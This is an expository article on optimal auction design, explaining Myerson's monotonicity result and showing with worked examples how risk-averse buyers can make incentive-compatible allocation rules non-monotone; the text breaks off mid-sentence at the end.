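# When the highest-value buyer need not win most often: monotonicity and Myerson's characterisation under non-linear utility

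## What does Myerson's characterisation say, and where does it use linear utility?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write the rules of a sale, a vote or a contract when the participants know things the rule-maker does not. One of its central problems is the optimal auction, in which a seller has a single good and several possible buyers. Each buyer knows the most they would pay, but the seller knows only how likely the various amounts are. The seller wants the procedure that brings in the most money on average. Roger Myerson (1981) solved this problem in *Optimal Auction Design* by first identifying which procedures can work when every buyer acts in their own interest, and then choosing the most profitable of them.

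Myerson's characterisation, the first half of that work, is that a procedure functions exactly when a buyer who values the good more never has a smaller chance of winning it, and average payments follow a particular formula. He assumed that buyers are risk neutral, meaning that a unit of money counts the same to them however rich or poor the sale leaves them. The proof is short, and it is easy to see where it uses this assumption.

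### The sale from one buyer's seat

Let v stand for a buyer's value, the most that buyer would pay to have the good for certain. Values lie between 0 and some upper limit b. F(v) is the probability that a buyer's value is v or less, and f(v) is the density, which is positive over the whole range. Different buyers' values are statistically independent, and nobody revises their own value on learning somebody else's. (Myerson allowed a limited form of revision, as when a rival's enthusiasm suggests that a painting is genuine. Nothing below depends on it.)

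A mechanism is a rule that turns buyers' reports into chances of winning and payments. Real auctions rarely ask buyers to report their values, but a mechanism that does can produce the same outcomes. Take any auction in which each buyer has a plan for what to bid at each value and can't gain by departing from it. The seller could instead ask for the values and place the planned bids on the buyers' behalf. If buyers report honestly, the outcome is the same. They have no reason to lie, because anyone who could gain by lying could have gained in the original auction by departing from their plan. Economists call this argument the revelation principle.

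Write x(z) for a buyer's chance of winning after reporting a value of z, averaged over the other buyers' reports, and p(z) for the average payment after the same report. A buyer whose value is v and who reports z expects a utility of

v x(z) − p(z).

Utility of this form, the value of what the buyer receives minus the payment, is called quasi-linear. K. C. Border, writing as kcb (2008), observed in *Preliminary notes on auction design* that it contains two kinds of risk neutrality, since it is linear in both the chance of winning and money. The buyer therefore cares only about x and p. For example, a buyer with a one-in-two chance of winning is indifferent between paying 1/2 only on winning and paying 1/4 win or lose.

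Independence matters here too. Hartline (2016), a textbook manuscript, notes that if values were correlated, a buyer's own value would be evidence about the rivals' values, so the chance of winning after a report of z would depend on the buyer's true value as well as on the report. A single function x(z) could not give that chance for every true value.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if no buyer can gain by misreporting, that is, if v x(v) − p(v) ≥ v x(z) − p(z) for all v and z. It satisfies the participation constraint if a buyer's utility from reporting honestly, U(v) = v x(v) − p(v), is never below zero, the utility of staying out.

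The allocation rule x is monotone when a higher value never lowers the buyer's own chance of winning. Economists also use the word for a different property, that the seller's revenue rises when the whole distribution of values shifts upwards. *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012) proves that this property holds with one good. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny showed that it can fail with several goods, and *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) adds a distinct failure for market-clearing prices. Those results compare revenue across different distributions of values, whereas Myerson's monotonicity concerns how one buyer's chance of winning changes with that buyer's own value when the distribution is fixed.

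### Two constraints, added together

Take a value v and a higher value v'. Let x and p be the chance of winning and the payment that go with an honest report of v, and x' and p' those that go with an honest report of v'. The high-value buyer must not want to report v:

v' x' − p' ≥ v' x − p.

The low-value buyer must not want to report v':

v x − p ≥ v x' − p'.

Now add the two inequalities. Both sides of the sum contain −p − p', so the payments cancel and leave v' x' + v x ≥ v' x + v x'. Rearranged, this is

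(x' − x)(v' − v) ≥ 0.

Since v' is greater than v, x' cannot be smaller than x, so an incentive-compatible allocation rule must be monotone. The proof uses no calculus or assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it applies to auctions with many rounds or charges for losers as well as to simple sealed bids.

The cancellation is the step that needs linear utility. It works because a payment of p' lowers either buyer's utility by p', whatever else happens to that buyer. Once the payments cancel, the two reports differ only in the chance of winning, so the remaining inequality must concern those chances. When utility is non-linear, the payments no longer cancel, and Fu, Hartline and Hoy (2018) point out in *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* that equilibrium then no longer implies a monotone rule.

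Suppose that utility is linear and a seller offers a single buyer, who values the good at v, three options: a one-in-two chance of the good for 1/8, the good for certain for 1/2, or nothing. Choosing the certain purchase over the lottery raises the chance of winning by 1/2 and the payment by 3/8, so it is worthwhile when v/2 is at least 3/8, or v is at least 3/4. Similarly, the lottery is worth buying over nothing when v is at least 1/4. Every buyer can exchange money for a chance of winning on the same terms, and buyers with higher values buy a greater chance.

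### What the buyer must pay

The same constraints pin down the payments. A buyer with value v who reports z gets whatever an honest buyer with value z would get, plus the difference in value whenever the good arrives:

v x(z) − p(z) = U(z) + (v − z) x(z).

Incentive compatibility therefore requires U(v) ≥ U(z) + (v − z) x(z) for all v and z. Apply this to two values a small distance d apart, once in each direction, and it gives

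d x(v) ≤ U(v + d) − U(v) ≤ d x(v + d).

Over a tiny step, then, honest utility grows at the rate x(v). Because x is monotone it has an integral, and adding up the steps from zero gives U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds. Since p(v) is v x(v) − U(v), the payment must be

p(v) = v x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(s) ds − U(0).

This is the payment identity. Once the seller has chosen the allocation rule and the utility of the lowest type, average payments are fixed. In the menu above, a buyer with value 0.8 buys the good for certain. The integral is 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) + 1 × (0.8 − 3/4) = 0.30, so the buyer pays 0.8 − 0.30 = 1/2, which is the price on the menu.

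kcb uses a geometric argument that shows both results at once. For each possible report, the graph of the buyer's utility against their true value is a straight line whose slope is the chance of winning. An honest buyer is always on the highest line available. The slope along the upper edge of a set of straight lines never decreases from left to right, so the chance of winning never falls as the true value rises.

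The converse also holds. If x is monotone and payments are set by the identity, no buyer gains by misreporting. A buyer with value v who reports z loses U(v) − U(z) − (v − z) x(z), which by the identity equals the integral of x(s) − x(z) as s runs from z to v. If z is below v, then x(s) is at least x(z) throughout, so the loss is zero or more. If z is above v, the integrand is zero or negative but the integral runs in the reverse direction, so the loss is again zero or more. Since x is never negative, U never falls as v rises, so every buyer is willing to participate if U(0) is at least zero.

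### Virtual value and the price of one half

Myerson's next move was to average the payment identity over all values. In the average, the integral term counts x(s) once for every buyer whose value lies above s, and the probability of such a value is 1 − F(s). Collecting terms gives

expected payment = ∫₀ᵇ [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] x(v) f(v) dv − U(0).

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value. Expected revenue from a buyer is the expected virtual value of the types that get the good, minus the lowest type's utility. A revenue-maximising seller sets that utility to zero.

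Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, explains the subtraction as revenue lost on buyers with higher values. If the seller sells slightly more often to buyers in a narrow band around v, those buyers pay about v for each extra sale. But the payment identity then requires the seller to leave more utility to everyone above the band, and so to take less money from them. The ratio arises because there are 1 − F(v) buyers above the band for every f(v) in it. Hartline also shows that the virtual value is a monopolist's marginal revenue. If a posted price sells with probability q, the virtual value at that price is the rate at which revenue changes as q increases.

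If there is one buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1], then F(v) = v, f(v) = 1, and the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2 and positive above it. The seller should therefore sell to every type above 1/2 and to none below. For a type above 1/2, the payment identity gives v − (v − 1/2) = 1/2, so the best mechanism is a price of 1/2. Half of all types accept it, so revenue is 1/4.

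A price of t earns t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2. The virtual-value argument proves the stronger result that no menu of lotteries, entry fee or haggling scheme can earn more than 1/4. The menu with the half-chance lottery earns only 3/16, because the half of types between 1/4 and 3/4 pay 1/8 each and the quarter above 3/4 pay 1/2 each. The types who choose the lottery have virtual values that average zero, and those between 1/2 and 3/4 would otherwise have paid 1/2.

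Virtual values and payments agree on average over all types, but not for each buyer. At a price of 1/2, a buyer with value 0.6 has a virtual value of 0.2 and a buyer with value 1 has a virtual value of 1, but both pay 1/2.

### Several buyers and reserve prices

With several buyers, expected revenue is the expected virtual value of the winner. The seller would therefore give the good to the buyer with the highest virtual value, and keep it if every virtual value is below the seller's own value for the good (assumed to be zero from here on unless stated otherwise). This rule is monotone when virtual value rises with value, which Myerson called the regular case. If the buyers also share one distribution, the highest-value buyer wins whenever their value is above a minimum. The seller can achieve this with a second-price auction whose reserve price is the value at which virtual value is zero.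 The highest bidder wins if their bid meets the reserve, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. For two buyers with values uniform on [0,1], Hartline calculates that a reserve price of 1/2 raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, independently reached the same reserve price for a narrower family of auctions. They found that it does not depend on the number of buyers and always exceeds the seller's own value for the good. To explain why it exceeds that value, they consider two buyers and a reserve price set a small amount d above it. The seller loses a sale only if both buyers' values fall in the band between the seller's value and the reserve. This has a probability of order d², and the loss is of order d, so the expected loss is of order d³. The seller gains an amount of order d when one buyer's value falls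 in the band and the other's lies above it. This has a probability of order d, so the expected gain is of order d², which exceeds the expected loss when d is small.

If the buyers have different distributions, the buyer with the lower value sometimes wins. In an example of Hartline's, one buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0,2], so their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. At values of 0.8 and 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first buyer wins despite valuing the good less. Monotonicity requires only that a buyer win at least as often when their own value rises, and this holds for both buyers here.

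### Ironing

Virtual value does not always rise with value. Hartline gives the example of a buyer whose value is uniform on [0,3] with probability 3/4 and uniform on (3,8] with probability 1/4. The virtual value is 2v − 4 below 3 and 2v − 8 above 3, so it climbs to 2, drops to −2 and climbs again. A seller who followed virtual values would sell to types between 2 and 3, refuse types between 3 and 4, and sell to types above 4. No payments can make the buyer report truthfully under this rule, because a buyer with a value of 3.5 would report 2.5.

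Myerson's remedy, ironing, averages the virtual value over an interval and so gives all types in it the same chance of winning. The construction goes as follows:

1. Replace each value by its rank q = F(v), and let h(q) be the virtual value at that rank.
2. Let H(q) be the running total of h from 0 to q. Where the virtual value falls, H bends the wrong way.
3. Find the highest convex curve G that nowhere exceeds H. It follows H in some places and cuts straight across underneath it in others.
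4. Take the slope of G at q. This is the ironed virtual value of the type with rank q, and it never falls.

The seller then gives the good to the buyer with the highest ironed virtual value, if that is positive, and breaks ties at random. This maximises expected revenue among monotone allocation rules. For any such rule, expected ironed virtual value is at least as large as expected revenue, and the two are equal if the rule is flat wherever G lies below H. The seller's rule is flat there, so it attains the bound. In Hartline's example, the straight stretch runs from a value of about 2.38 to about 4.38, and the ironed virtual value on it is about 0.76. Two buyers with values of 2.5 and 4 would therefore have equal chances of winning. With a single buyer, the seller would set a price of 2, which earns 1 in expectation, compared with 0.8 at a price of 4.

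*Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) still uses the construction, with an arbitrary function of value in place of Myerson's virtual value. Its purpose is to satisfy the monotonicity constraint. If incentive compatibility did not require a monotone rule, a falling virtual value would not by itself need correcting.

### Revenue equivalence and the buyer's indifference to risk

Since the allocation rule and the lowest type's utility determine every average payment, any two auctions that share both must yield the same expected revenue. Myerson stated this as a corollary, the revenue-equivalence theorem, and used it to derive William Vickrey's earlier comparisons of standard auctions. If two buyers have values uniform on [0,1] and the buyer with the higher value always wins, then x(v) = v and the payment identity gives p(v) = v²/2, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. Hartline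 shows how three auctions produce this average payment. In a first-price auction, each buyer bids v/2 and pays it with probability v. In a second-price auction, each bids v and pays v/2 on average after winning. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, each bids v²/2 and always pays it.

The three auctions expose the buyer to very different risks. First-price bidders know in advance what they will pay if they win, second-price bidders do not, and all-pay bidders can pay and get nothing. Only a risk-neutral buyer would be indifferent to these differences. Riley and Samuelson showed in the same 1981 article that the first-price auction earns more than the ascending auction when buyers are risk averse.

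When Myerson dropped the assumption that buyers' values are independent, he conceded that his analysis relies heavily on risk neutrality. In his example, two buyers each have a value of 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. The seller sells to a buyer with the highest reported value, at that value. Any buyer who reports 10 must also take a side-bet, paying 30 if the rival reports 100 and receiving 15 if the rival reports 10. If the buyer's value is 10, the rival's is 100 with probability 1/3, so the bet is worth zero on average. If the buyer's value is 100, the rival's is 100 with probability 2/3, so a buyer who falsely reports 10 loses 15 on the bet on average. This exactly cancels the expected gain from buying at the lower price. The seller therefore collects the full value of the good, 70 on average. A risk-averse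 buyer with a value of 10 would reject the bet, because it offers no average gain to compensate for the risk.

### Three claims

Myerson's result, often quoted as just "the allocation must be monotone", contains three claims that need linear utility for different reasons.

- Necessity: if a mechanism is incentive compatible, its allocation rule is monotone.
- Sufficiency: for every monotone allocation rule there are payments that make it incentive compatible.
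- Monotone optimum: the mechanism that earns the seller the most has a monotone allocation rule.

The proof that monotonicity is necessary for incentive compatibility relies on payments cancelling. The proof of sufficiency uses the fact that a buyer with value v who reports z is better off by (v − z) x(z) than an honest buyer with value z. This difference depends on the chance of winning, not on how the payments are split between winning and losing. In Myerson's setting, the optimal mechanism is incentive compatible, so it must be monotone and no separate proof is needed.

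Without linear utility, the necessity of monotonicity can no longer be used to show that the optimal rule is monotone. A counterexample to necessity would show that the seller can use a non-monotone rule, but the optimal rule might still be monotone. An optimal mechanism with a non-monotone rule would, however, refute necessity, because the seller can only choose among mechanisms in which buyers report honestly.

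## How can a buyer who values the good more choose to win it less often?

Monotonicity can fail even with one buyer and two possible values. Fu and colleagues construct a sale to a buyer who values the good at either 3 or 4 and has capped utility. The buyer's utility equals their surplus w, the value of the good minus the price, up to a limit C and is flat beyond it, so u(w) = min(w, C). Here C is 2, so a buyer who values the good at 4 is as happy to pay 2 for it as to pay 1.

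Capped utility is a simple form of risk aversion. A buyer whose utility is capped at 2 is indifferent between a certain surplus of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, because none of these amounts exceeds the cap. An even chance of 1 or 3 is worth only 1.5 to the same buyer, who would rather have the average, 2, for certain. Fu and colleagues accept that such preferences are unrealistic, but use them because they keep the incentive constraints linear, which makes the seller's problem tractable.

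### Two offers and four utilities

The buyer chooses between two offers, and pays nothing under either if the good does not arrive.

- The mixed-price offer gives the buyer the good at a price of 1 with probability 1/2 and at a price of 3 with probability 1/3.
- The fixed-price offer gives the buyer the good at a price of 2 with probability 2/3.

A buyer who reports a value of 3 gets the mixed-price offer, and a buyer who reports 4 gets the fixed-price offer. Each buyer's expected utility from each offer is as follows.

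| Offer | Chance of winning | Utility to a buyer with value 3 | Utility to a buyer with value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-price (report 3) | 5/6 | 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1 | 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 4/3 |
| Fixed-price (report 4) | 2/3 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 |

A buyer with value 3 would lose 1/3 by misreporting, and a buyer with value 4 gets 4/3 either way. Nobody gains by misreporting, so the mechanism is incentive compatible, and everybody does better by taking part than by staying out. Yet the chance of winning falls from 5/6 to 2/3 as the value rises from 3 to 4.

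The limit on utility affects only one entry in the table. When a buyer with value 4 takes the mixed-price offer and wins at a price of 1, the surplus is 3 but counts as 2. If utility were linear, the mixed-price offer would be worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 11/6 to this buyer, more than the 4/3 from the fixed-price offer, so the buyer would report 3. The low price of 1 helps attract a buyer with value 3, but a buyer with value 4 gains utility from only half of the discount from 3 to 1.

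The example also works without the tie at 4/3, and with utility that rises slowly above the limit instead of staying flat. Suppose the seller raises the chance of winning in the fixed-price offer to 3/4, which is still below the mixed-price offer's 5/6. A buyer with value 4 now gets utility 3/2 from the fixed-price offer and strictly prefers it. A buyer with value 3 gets only 3/4 from it and still strictly prefers the mixed-price offer. Now let each unit of surplus beyond 2 add k to utility. This raises the value-4 buyer's utility from the mixed-price offer to 4/3 + k/2, so that buyer still prefers the fixed-price offer as long as k is below 1/3.

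### Adding the constraints again

Adding the incentive constraints of two types, as in Myerson's proof, is useful even when the buyer is risk-averse, because part of the argument still holds.

Let v and v' be the lower and higher values. The lower type's offer brings the good with probability x at a price b, which may be random, and the higher type's offer brings it with probability x' at a price b'. The offers may also involve payments when the buyer loses. Write l and l' for the expected utility that comes from losing under each offer, and E for an average over the possible prices. The buyer with the higher value must not want the lower type's offer:

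x' E[u(v' − b')] + l' ≥ x E[u(v' − b)] + l.

The buyer with the lower value must not want the higher type's offer:

x E[u(v − b)] + l ≥ x' E[u(v − b')] + l'.

A buyer who loses has no good to value, so l and l' are the same for both buyers and cancel in the sum. The prices paid on winning are inside the function u and do not cancel. What remains is

x' E[u(v' − b') − u(v − b')] ≥ x E[u(v' − b) − u(v − b)].

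Each side measures how much better off the higher-value buyer is than the lower-value buyer when both hold the same offer. This advantage must be at least as large under the higher-value buyer's offer as under the lower-value buyer's.

A difference in utility is the sum of many small increments. Write m(w) for marginal utility, the rate at which u rises when surplus is w. The condition then becomes

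x' ∫ E[m(s − b')] ds ≥ x ∫ E[m(s − b)] ds,

where s runs from v to v' in both integrals. If utility is linear, m is always 1 and the condition reduces to x' ≥ x, which is Myerson's monotonicity. If the buyer is risk averse, m falls as surplus grows. A higher price on winning leaves the buyer with less surplus and therefore a higher marginal utility, and this can make up for a lower chance of winning.

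In the example, s runs from 3 to 4. Under the fixed-price offer, surplus runs from 1 to 2, where marginal utility is 1, so the left side is 2/3. Under the mixed-price offer, a price of 1 leaves a surplus between 2 and 3, where marginal utility is 0. A price of 3 leaves a surplus between 0 and 1, where marginal utility is 1. The right side is 1/2 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two sides equal the differences between the last two columns of the table, and the left side is larger even though the fixed-price offer has the lower chance of winning.

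The inequality is the sum of the two constraints, so it can hold even when one of them fails. For example, if the seller cut the chance of winning in the fixed-price offer to 1/2, the left side would be 1/2, which is still above 1/3. But a buyer with value 4 would get a utility of only 1 from that offer, so they would report a value of 3 instead.

Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, derived the same weighting for small changes in value. When each type pays a single price b(v) on winning, and utility depends on v − b(v), an honest buyer's utility grows with value at the rate x(v) m(v − b(v)), whereas Myerson's rate was x(v) alone. Maskin and Riley also proved a partial converse. If an honest buyer's utility grows at this rate, and neither the chance of winning nor the price on winning ever falls as value rises, no buyer gains by lying.

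### More than two values

The same two offers also produce non-monotonicity over a continuous range of values, so it does not depend on a gap between two types. One example is the version in which the fixed-price offer gives the buyer a 3/4 chance of winning and the buyer's value can be anything from 3 to 5.

The mixed-price offer gives such a buyer a utility of 1 + (v − 3)/3, because winning at a price of 1 always reaches the limit and winning at a price of 3 never exceeds it. The fixed-price offer gives 3/4 × (v − 2) for values up to 4, and 3/2 for higher values. Buyers with values between 3 and 3.6 therefore choose the mixed-price offer and win with probability 5/6. Buyers between 3.6 and 4.5 choose the fixed-price offer and win with probability 3/4. Buyers above 4.5 also choose the mixed-price offer, so their probability of winning is 5/6.

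In kcb's geometric version of Myerson's proof, the graphs of utility against value were straight lines. Two straight lines cross at most once, so a buyer who switched away from an offer would never switch back as their value rose. Here the graphs bend, so they can cross more than once. The fixed-price offer overtakes the mixed-price offer at a value of 3.6, where its graph is steeper because every win leaves the buyer's utility below the limit of 2. At 4.5 its graph is flat because every win already brings the full utility of 2, while a buyer who wins at a price of 3 under the mixed-price offer still benefits from extra value.

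### Offers with several dimensions

For a risk-neutral buyer, the chance of winning and the average payment fully describe an offer. To describe an auction for risk-averse buyers, Maskin and Riley need three elements: the chance of winning, the payment on winning and the payment on losing. Either payment may be random. They distinguish two ways a seller can expose a buyer to risk. The seller can make money worth more or less to the buyer after winning than after losing, or can make the payment vary even when the buyer knows whether they have won.

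The example works only with random prices. Suppose the seller replaced the two prices in the mixed-price offer with their average on winning, 1.80. A buyer with value 3 would still get 5/6 × 1.2 = 1 and pay 3/2 on average. A buyer with value 4 who took this offer would have a surplus of 2.2 on every win, which counts as 2, and would get 5/6 × 2 = 5/3. No win is worth more than 2 to this buyer, so as long as losers receive nothing, the seller could keep them from reporting 3 only by giving them at least a 5/6 chance of winning.

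The spread of prices lowers the expected utility of a buyer with value 4, whose surpluses of 1 and 3 fall on either side of the limit, but not that of a buyer with value 3, whose surpluses of 0 and 2 are both within it. Maskin and Riley describe this as a general principle of selling to risk-averse buyers. The seller needs to stop eager buyers from bidding low, and one way to do this is to make low bids risky in a way that hurts eager buyers more than reluctant ones.

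Payments on losing can have the same effect without any randomness in the price. Fu and colleagues rule such payments out, but suppose the seller can make them, and consider two new offers to the same buyer:

- a 9/10 chance of the good at a price of 1, with nothing paid on losing;
- a 1/2 chance of the good at a price of 2, with the seller paying the buyer 2 on losing.

A buyer with value 3 gets 1.8 from the 9/10 chance and 1.5 from the 1/2 chance. A buyer with value 4 gets 1.8 from the 9/10 chance and 2 from the 1/2 chance, which leaves them equally well off whether they win or lose. The buyer who values the good more therefore strictly prefers to win it about half as often. The seller makes no money on average from the buyer with value 4, but the offer is incentive compatible.

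Allocation rules can also fall with type when utility is linear in money, if the good has several attributes. García (2004), in *Monotonicity in direct revelation mechanisms*, studied a buyer with quasi-linear utility whose private information is a single number. Incentive compatibility then requires only that a weighted sum of the changes in the attributes never be negative as the type rises. The weight on an attribute reflects how strongly its value to the buyer depends on their type. For example, if a buyer of type t values amounts y and z of two attributes at t(y + 2z), then y may fall by up to two units for every unit by which z rises. At least one attribute must not fall, but an observer who looks at only one may see it fall.

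Moore and Matthews (1987), in *Monopoly Provision of Quality and Warranties*, had already found this pattern in a product line whose items differ in price, quality and warranty. Buyers who value the product more pay higher prices and bring the monopolist more profit, but they may receive lower quality or less warranty cover. An auction offer to a risk-averse buyer also has several attributes. One is the chance of winning, which can fall as the buyer's value rises if the other attributes change enough.

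### Curved utility without lotteries

Non-linear utility does not break monotonicity by itself. Suppose a buyer with value v faces no uncertainty and must choose between getting the good and paying b, or going without it and paying a. As long as the buyer prefers more surplus to less, they take the good if v − b is at least −a, whatever the shape of u, and so would any buyer with a higher value. The curvature of u matters only when the buyer compares lotteries.

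In a second-price auction, honest bidding gives a buyer the best available outcome whatever the rivals bid, so the auction is incentive compatible whatever the buyers' attitudes to risk, as Fu and colleagues note. In a mechanism where honesty is best only on average, a risk-averse buyer may weigh the same outcomes differently and prefer to lie.

Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, extend the argument well beyond a single good. They study mechanisms in which each report leads to one certain outcome and one payment, given the others' reports. Incentive compatibility means that honest reporting is best whatever the others report. They show that, without quasi-linear utility, it is still equivalent to a monotonicity condition together with a posted-price property, which says that, with the others' reports fixed, any two reports that lead to the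 same outcome must carry the same payment. The result requires a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences.

It also matters whether the outcomes can be ranked. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, prove that a seller can implement exactly the monotone rules, with or without quasi-linear utility, when three conditions hold. Types and outcomes must each lie on a single scale, money must be enough to compensate the buyer for any change of outcome, and preferences must satisfy a strict form of single crossing: if one type is willing to take the larger of two outcomes at its extra cost, every higher type strictly prefers to. They point out that when some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other, single crossing no longer excludes non-monotone rules. A 5/6 chance of winning at uncertain prices and a 2/3 chance at a known price are hard to place on one scale,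 because ranking them by the chance of winning ignores the price risk, which was the reason for the buyer's choice.

### A better mechanism for the seller

The original mechanism earns the seller less than it could. Under the fixed-price offer, a buyer with value 4 goes without the good a third of the time. Suppose the seller instead sells them the good at a price of 4 in those cases.

A sale at 4 leaves a buyer with value 4 no surplus, so honest reporting still gives them 4/3, the same as reporting 3. A buyer with value 3 who reported 4 would now risk paying 4, and would get 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, down from 2/3, so all the constraints still hold. The average payment from a buyer with value 4 doubles from 4/3 to 8/3, which raises revenue however likely that value is. The buyer with value 4 now wins for certain, so the allocation rule is monotone again.

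This improvement is possible because 4 is the highest value and there are no rivals. If some buyers had higher values, a sale at 4 would give them another reason to misreport, and with other buyers present, the seller might have a better use for the unsold third. In this example, even the improved mechanism earns less than a plain price of 3, which both types are willing to pay. The plain price brings in 3 for certain, while the mechanism brings in 3/2 from a buyer with value 3 and 8/3 from a buyer with value 4.

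The example therefore shows that truthful reporting doesn't require monotonicity, but it doesn't show that the seller's best mechanism is non-monotone. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* contains a case with the same limitation. The buyer is risk neutral but refuses any chance of a loss. The seller has two units, and the buyer values each at between 5 and 7. A buyer who reports a value below 6 gets both units for 10. A buyer who reports 6 or more gets one unit and pays either 6 or nothing, with equal probability. A buyer with a value of 5 would gain 2 on average by reporting 6, but won't do so because they might pay 6 for a unit worth 5. Buyers with higher values therefore get fewer units, yet everyone reports truthfully. However, the seller collects only 3 on average from buyers who report 6 or more, and could have sold both units to every buyer for 10.

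For that setting, the paper proves that every revenue-optimal auction is monotone. The theorem covers a family of constraints that restrict high-value buyers no more than low-value ones and do not limit how much a buyer can spend. It does not cover capped utility, which changes how much a buyer cares about surplus but does not restrict what they can report.

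## What must rise with value when risk aversion is constant?

The capped-utility examples show that honest reporting is compatible with a chance of winning that falls as the buyer's value rises, but they do not establish what honest reporting requires. The requirements are fully known for buyers with constant absolute risk aversion. Such a buyer's utility from a surplus of w is 1 − exp(−r w), where r is the degree of risk aversion. Charging the same fee in every outcome multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so it never changes which of two lotteries the buyer prefers.

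Matthews (1983), in *Selling to Risk Averse Buyers with Unobservable Tastes*, studied the seller's problem with buyers of this kind. The derivation below is a separate, direct calculation that agrees with Matthews's results where the two overlap.

### Splitting off the buyer's value

Suppose an offer brings the good with probability x, and the buyer pays b on winning and a on losing. Either payment may be random, and a negative payment means that the seller pays the buyer. The surplus is v − b after winning and −a after losing, so expected utility is

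1 − x E[exp(−r(v − b))] − (1 − x) E[exp(r a)].

The first exponential is the product of exp(−r v) and exp(r b), and only exp(−r v) involves the buyer's value. Now set

k = exp(−r v), z = x E[exp(r b)], y = (1 − x) E[exp(r a)].

Expected utility becomes 1 − (k z + y), so the buyer chooses the report that minimises k z + y. Here k represents the buyer's value, and it falls from 1 as the value rises from zero. The other two numbers describe the offer. The chance of winning, weighted more heavily the higher the price on winning, is z, and the chance of losing, weighted in the same way by the price on losing, is y.

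Because k z + y is linear in k, Myerson's argument works again. Take a value v and a higher value v', so that k' is smaller than k. Neither buyer must want the other's offer:

k' z' + y' ≤ k' z + y,

k z + y ≤ k z' + y'.

In the sum, y and y' cancel, as the payments did in Myerson's proof, leaving (k − k')(z' − z) ≥ 0. So z must rise with value or stay the same. The first inequality also gives y − y' ≥ k'(z' − z), so y can never rise with value.

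The converse also holds. If z never falls, and y stays positive and drops by k times each small increase in z, then nobody gains by misreporting. As r shrinks towards zero, exp(r b) approaches 1, z approaches x, and the condition becomes Myerson's.

### How little this says about the chance of winning

Pick any positive z and y, and any x strictly between 0 and 1. The seller can produce that z and y with fixed payments of

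b = (1/r) ln(z/x) and a = (1/r) ln(y/(1 − x)).

Incentive compatibility therefore restricts z and y but leaves x free. If the seller gives every report the same z and y, every buyer is indifferent between all reports. Any allocation rule strictly between 0 and 1 is then incentive compatible, even one that always falls as value rises. For example, with r = 1 and z = y = 1/2, every buyer is indifferent between the following offers.

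| Chance of winning | Payment on winning | Payment on losing | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.588 | 1.609 | −0.368 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.405 | −0.131 |
| 0.10 | 1.609 | −0.588 | −0.368 |

A seller could give the 0.90 chance to buyers with low values and the 0.10 chance to buyers with high values, and no buyer would have a reason to lie. The seller would lose money, though, because only the free 0.50 chance breaks even.

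Honesty that rests on indifference is fragile, but a small change makes the preferences strict. Keep r = 1 and consider two offers:

- Offer A gives the good with probability 1/2, free of charge.
- Offer B gives the good with probability 1/4. The buyer pays 0.90 on winning and receives 0.494 on losing.

k z + y is 0.5k + 0.5 for offer A and about 0.615k + 0.458 for offer B. It is lower, and therefore better, for B when k is below about 0.368, which means a value above 1. Buyers with such values strictly prefer B and win half as often as buyers with values below 1, who strictly prefer A.

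Offer B works as insurance because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Under A, a buyer with a value of 2 gets a surplus of 2 on winning and nothing on losing. Under B, the same buyer gets 1.10 on winning and 0.494 on losing. A buyer with a value of 0.5 has little to insure, and would have a surplus of −0.40 after winning under B.

The seller loses 0.146 on average on each buyer who takes B. An entry fee can cover this loss without changing anyone's choice between A and B, because buyers pay it whatever the outcome. If no value is below 0.5, every buyer will pay 0.20 to enter. The seller then earns 0.20 from each buyer who chooses A and about 0.05 on average from each who chooses B. The seller would still earn more by charging a plain price of 0.5, which every buyer would pay.

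### If losers neither pay nor receive anything

All these examples require the payment on losing to vary between offers. If losers pay nothing, y is 1 − x. Since y cannot rise with value, x cannot fall, so Myerson's monotonicity holds again. Randomising the price on winning does not change this, because it affects only z. Under capped utility, by contrast, the mixed-price offer of Fu and colleagues violated monotonicity with random prices alone.

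How much the freedom in x matters therefore depends on whether the seller can charge or pay buyers who lose. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Possibly-Final Offers*, criticise the theory of optimal auctions for risk-averse buyers on this point, because in most actual bargaining no money changes hands if the two sides fail to agree. With constant absolute risk aversion, any sale in which losers neither pay nor receive money must give higher-value buyers at least as great a chance of getting the good.

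First-price and second-price auctions are also of that sort, and they provide a check on the calculation. Take two buyers with r = 1 and values uniform on [0,1]. The buyer with the higher value wins, so x = v and y = 1 − v in both auctions. Since y drops by k times each small increase in z, z must grow at the rate 1/k = exp(v), which gives z = exp(v) − 1. Both auctions have the same z and the same y, so every buyer should be indifferent between them. Matthews (1987) found the same indifference in *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* for buyers with constant absolute risk aversion and independent values.

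The seller earns more from the first-price auction. There, a buyer with a value of 1 bids ln(e − 1), or about 0.541. In the second-price auction the same buyer pays a random price that averages 0.5. Because the buyer dislikes the randomness, the lower average price makes the second-price auction no more attractive. *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion* (2011) makes the related point that, when buyers have constant absolute risk aversion, the best mechanism in which honesty is optimal whatever the rivals do may earn less than the best one in which honesty is optimal only on average.

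### Which chance of winning earns the most?

A seller who holds z and y fixed leaves every buyer's incentives untouched and can choose x purely for revenue. With fixed payments, average revenue from a type is x b + (1 − x) a, which equals

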